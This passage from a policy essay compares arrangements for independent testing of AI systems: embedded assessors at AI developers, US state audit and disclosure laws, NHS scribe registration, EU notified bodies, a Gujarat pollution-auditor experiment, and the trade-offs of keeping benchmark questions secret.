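In an early report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, which shows that an embedded evaluator can contradict its host in public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

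OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could mean that customers are already using a model when they learn what an assessor found.

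An evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. Evaluators can also have financial ties to a company's competitors. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. None of this shows that any of the four has slanted a finding, but NIST's definition requires a third party to have no interest in the transaction.

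METR's report on Anthropic is about the speed of AI research. It does not give hospitals an error rate for discharge summaries, and a vendor that wrote "built on an independently assessed model" in a brochure would be claiming credibility from an assessment of something else.

### Published frameworks and annual audits

US states are starting to require some outside scrutiny, and Illinois has the strictest law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028.

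California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

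A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with what they can see it doing. An auditor can also check what outsiders can't see, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, which is an advantage for Illinois. But the company writes its own framework, and an audit that only checked whether the company followed it would pass a company with a weak framework. It would also matter who picks the auditor, since a company could look at how auditors treated its competitors and choose a lenient one.

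These laws are about catastrophic risks. They don't require anyone to check an advertised hallucination rate, and most companies that sell summarizing tools to clinics are far too small to be covered.

### Medical note-takers in England

NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing products is the closest thing to a national standard for AI scribes. Under the guidance, a scribe that summarizes a consultation is likely to be a medical device, because it does more than transcribe. The vendor must then register it with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, at least in Class I, the lowest risk class. The vendor must also prepare a clinical safety case, which lists what could go wrong and how the vendor has reduced the danger. The hospital or practice must prepare another for its own use of the tool.

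This is more than Ontario asked for, but much of it still depends on the vendor's own claims. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare that their own products meet the requirements, and the regulator registers the devices without testing them. Only higher classes need a certificate from an outside body. The vendor's own clinical safety officer signs off its safety case. In January 2026, NHS England added a national registry of self-certified scribe suppliers.

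A registry like this helps exclude vendors that won't sign, and it makes a false statement easier to trace. But a practice that picks a listed scribe still doesn't know how often the scribe records the wrong drug. Finding out would require somebody to test all the listed products on the same recordings and publish each product's errors. Supply Ontario ran such a test but did not publish the errors for each product.

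### Outside assessment under the AI Act

Most vendors of high-risk systems under the AI Act will assess their own systems, and notified bodies will assess the rest. Under Annex VII, these bodies can see the training and test data, and they can demand access to the model if other ways of checking it have failed. A vendor that needs a certificate and doesn't get one can't legally sell the system.

The vendor usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees, but a public authority assesses police, immigration and asylum systems. The Act contains some protection against shopping around for a lenient assessor. Notified bodies must be independent of the vendor and its competitors, and they must inform one another when they refuse an approval. The vendor must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another body, but it can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

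### When factories chose their own auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether auditors' independence matters comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

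The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the terms:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team went back and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

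The auditors were third parties all along, so on this evidence third-party status alone doesn't solve the problem. Their reports changed because of changes to who picked the auditors, who paid them and whether anybody checked their work. Most of these changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions and expect a similar reading, while two careful clinicians may grade the same summary differently, so repeat checks would catch less. Factory auditors also had a clear legal limit to test against. The Gujarat terms would make an AI auditor more honest, but without such a limit, even an honest one could apply a test that has little to do with the buyer's work.

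Measured against Gujarat, the current arrangements have very different weaknesses:

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who controls publication | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AITE | NIST does the testing | NIST | A low published score |
| GSA clause | The government does the testing | The government | Suspension or loss of the contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | No penalty that METR can impose |
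| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | The assessors, subject to redactions and requested delays | No penalty that they can impose |
| EU notified bodies | Usually the vendor | Mostly the vendor, as test reports stay confidential | No certificate, so no legal sale |

AITE has the most independent tester, but its findings have almost no consequences. Notified bodies can keep a product off the market, but they depend on vendors for business. The GSA clause is strong on both independence and consequences, but it lets one customer write the test, mark it and decide the penalty. None of the five arrangements has a second team routinely repeat a sample of the first team's work, as in Gujarat.

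### Secret questions and open rules

If a tester publishes its questions, vendors can train on them, and even the Association for Competitive Technology acknowledges this as a reason for secrecy. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. A contractor that failed a secret test because of faulty prompts, like those the National Fair Housing Alliance found in its own test, couldn't point them out.

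Keeping a benchmark's questions secret can also hide who has seen them. In late 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Many people learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept back a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Because OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access, the secrecy did little to help anyone compare OpenAI with them.

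The June version of the GSA clause was meant to balance the two needs by requiring the government to disclose a test once it used the result against a contractor. That is fair to the contractor, but it uses up questions. If an agency has 2,000 questions and each test takes 200, ten disputes would use them all. An official might also hesitate to act on a bad result because doing so would mean disclosing the test.

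A tester can allow some scrutiny while keeping its questions secret. It can publish a few sample items, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, and let a reviewer with nothing to sell inspect the rest under a duty of confidentiality. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full test at the start of a contract. If the questions are later disclosed in a dispute, the contractor can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody altered them. This would come close to the fixed description that the small software companies asked for. After a year or two, the tester can retire the questions and release them all so that others can look for errors.

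Secrecy is much easier to justify for test questions than for the rules on who gets tested, what counts as failing and what the tester may tell the public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US government declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing of AI models, despite an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. Some of those documents may contain details that would help a vendor pass, but without the rest, outsiders cannot judge whether a government test is any more demanding than a vendor's own.
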